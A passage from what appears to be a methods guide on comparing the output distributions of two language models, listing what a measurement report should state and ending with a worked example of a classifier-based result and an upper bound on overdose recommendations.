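Combining proxies removes some of these failures. For example, the model that always recommends rest and the one that always recommends a painkiller have equal spreads, but a classifier would easily tell them apart. Even combined, though, the proxies don't measure how outputs differ on untested prompts.

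### What a report should state

Other people can interpret a measured difference only if the report includes at least the following:

- the exact names or versions of both models, the dates of sampling, and whether the comparison model is the true base, an earlier release or an open relative
- the source of the prompts, how many there were, and whether the measurer drew them at random or chose them
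- the number of responses per prompt, the temperature, truncation, length limit, system prompt and template, and any setting the service did not reveal
- the formula for the proxy, its unit (a token, a response or a set of responses), the direction of any KL divergence, and the embedder, judge or paraphraser used
- the same-model baseline, and an interval that accounts for variation between prompts
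- the size of change that the measurement would probably have detected, especially if it found none
- the upper limit for any behaviour that didn't occur, based on the number of prompts

An evaluator might report a result as follows. "We drew 500 prompts at random from our May support logs and sampled each model four times per prompt at T = 1 without truncation. On held-out prompts, a classifier identified the model with 85% accuracy (95% interval 82% to 88%). The lower end of that interval implies that the total variation distance per response, averaged over prompts of this kind, is at least 0.64. Neither model recommended an overdose, so the upper limit on the rate for each is 0.6% of responses to such prompts."
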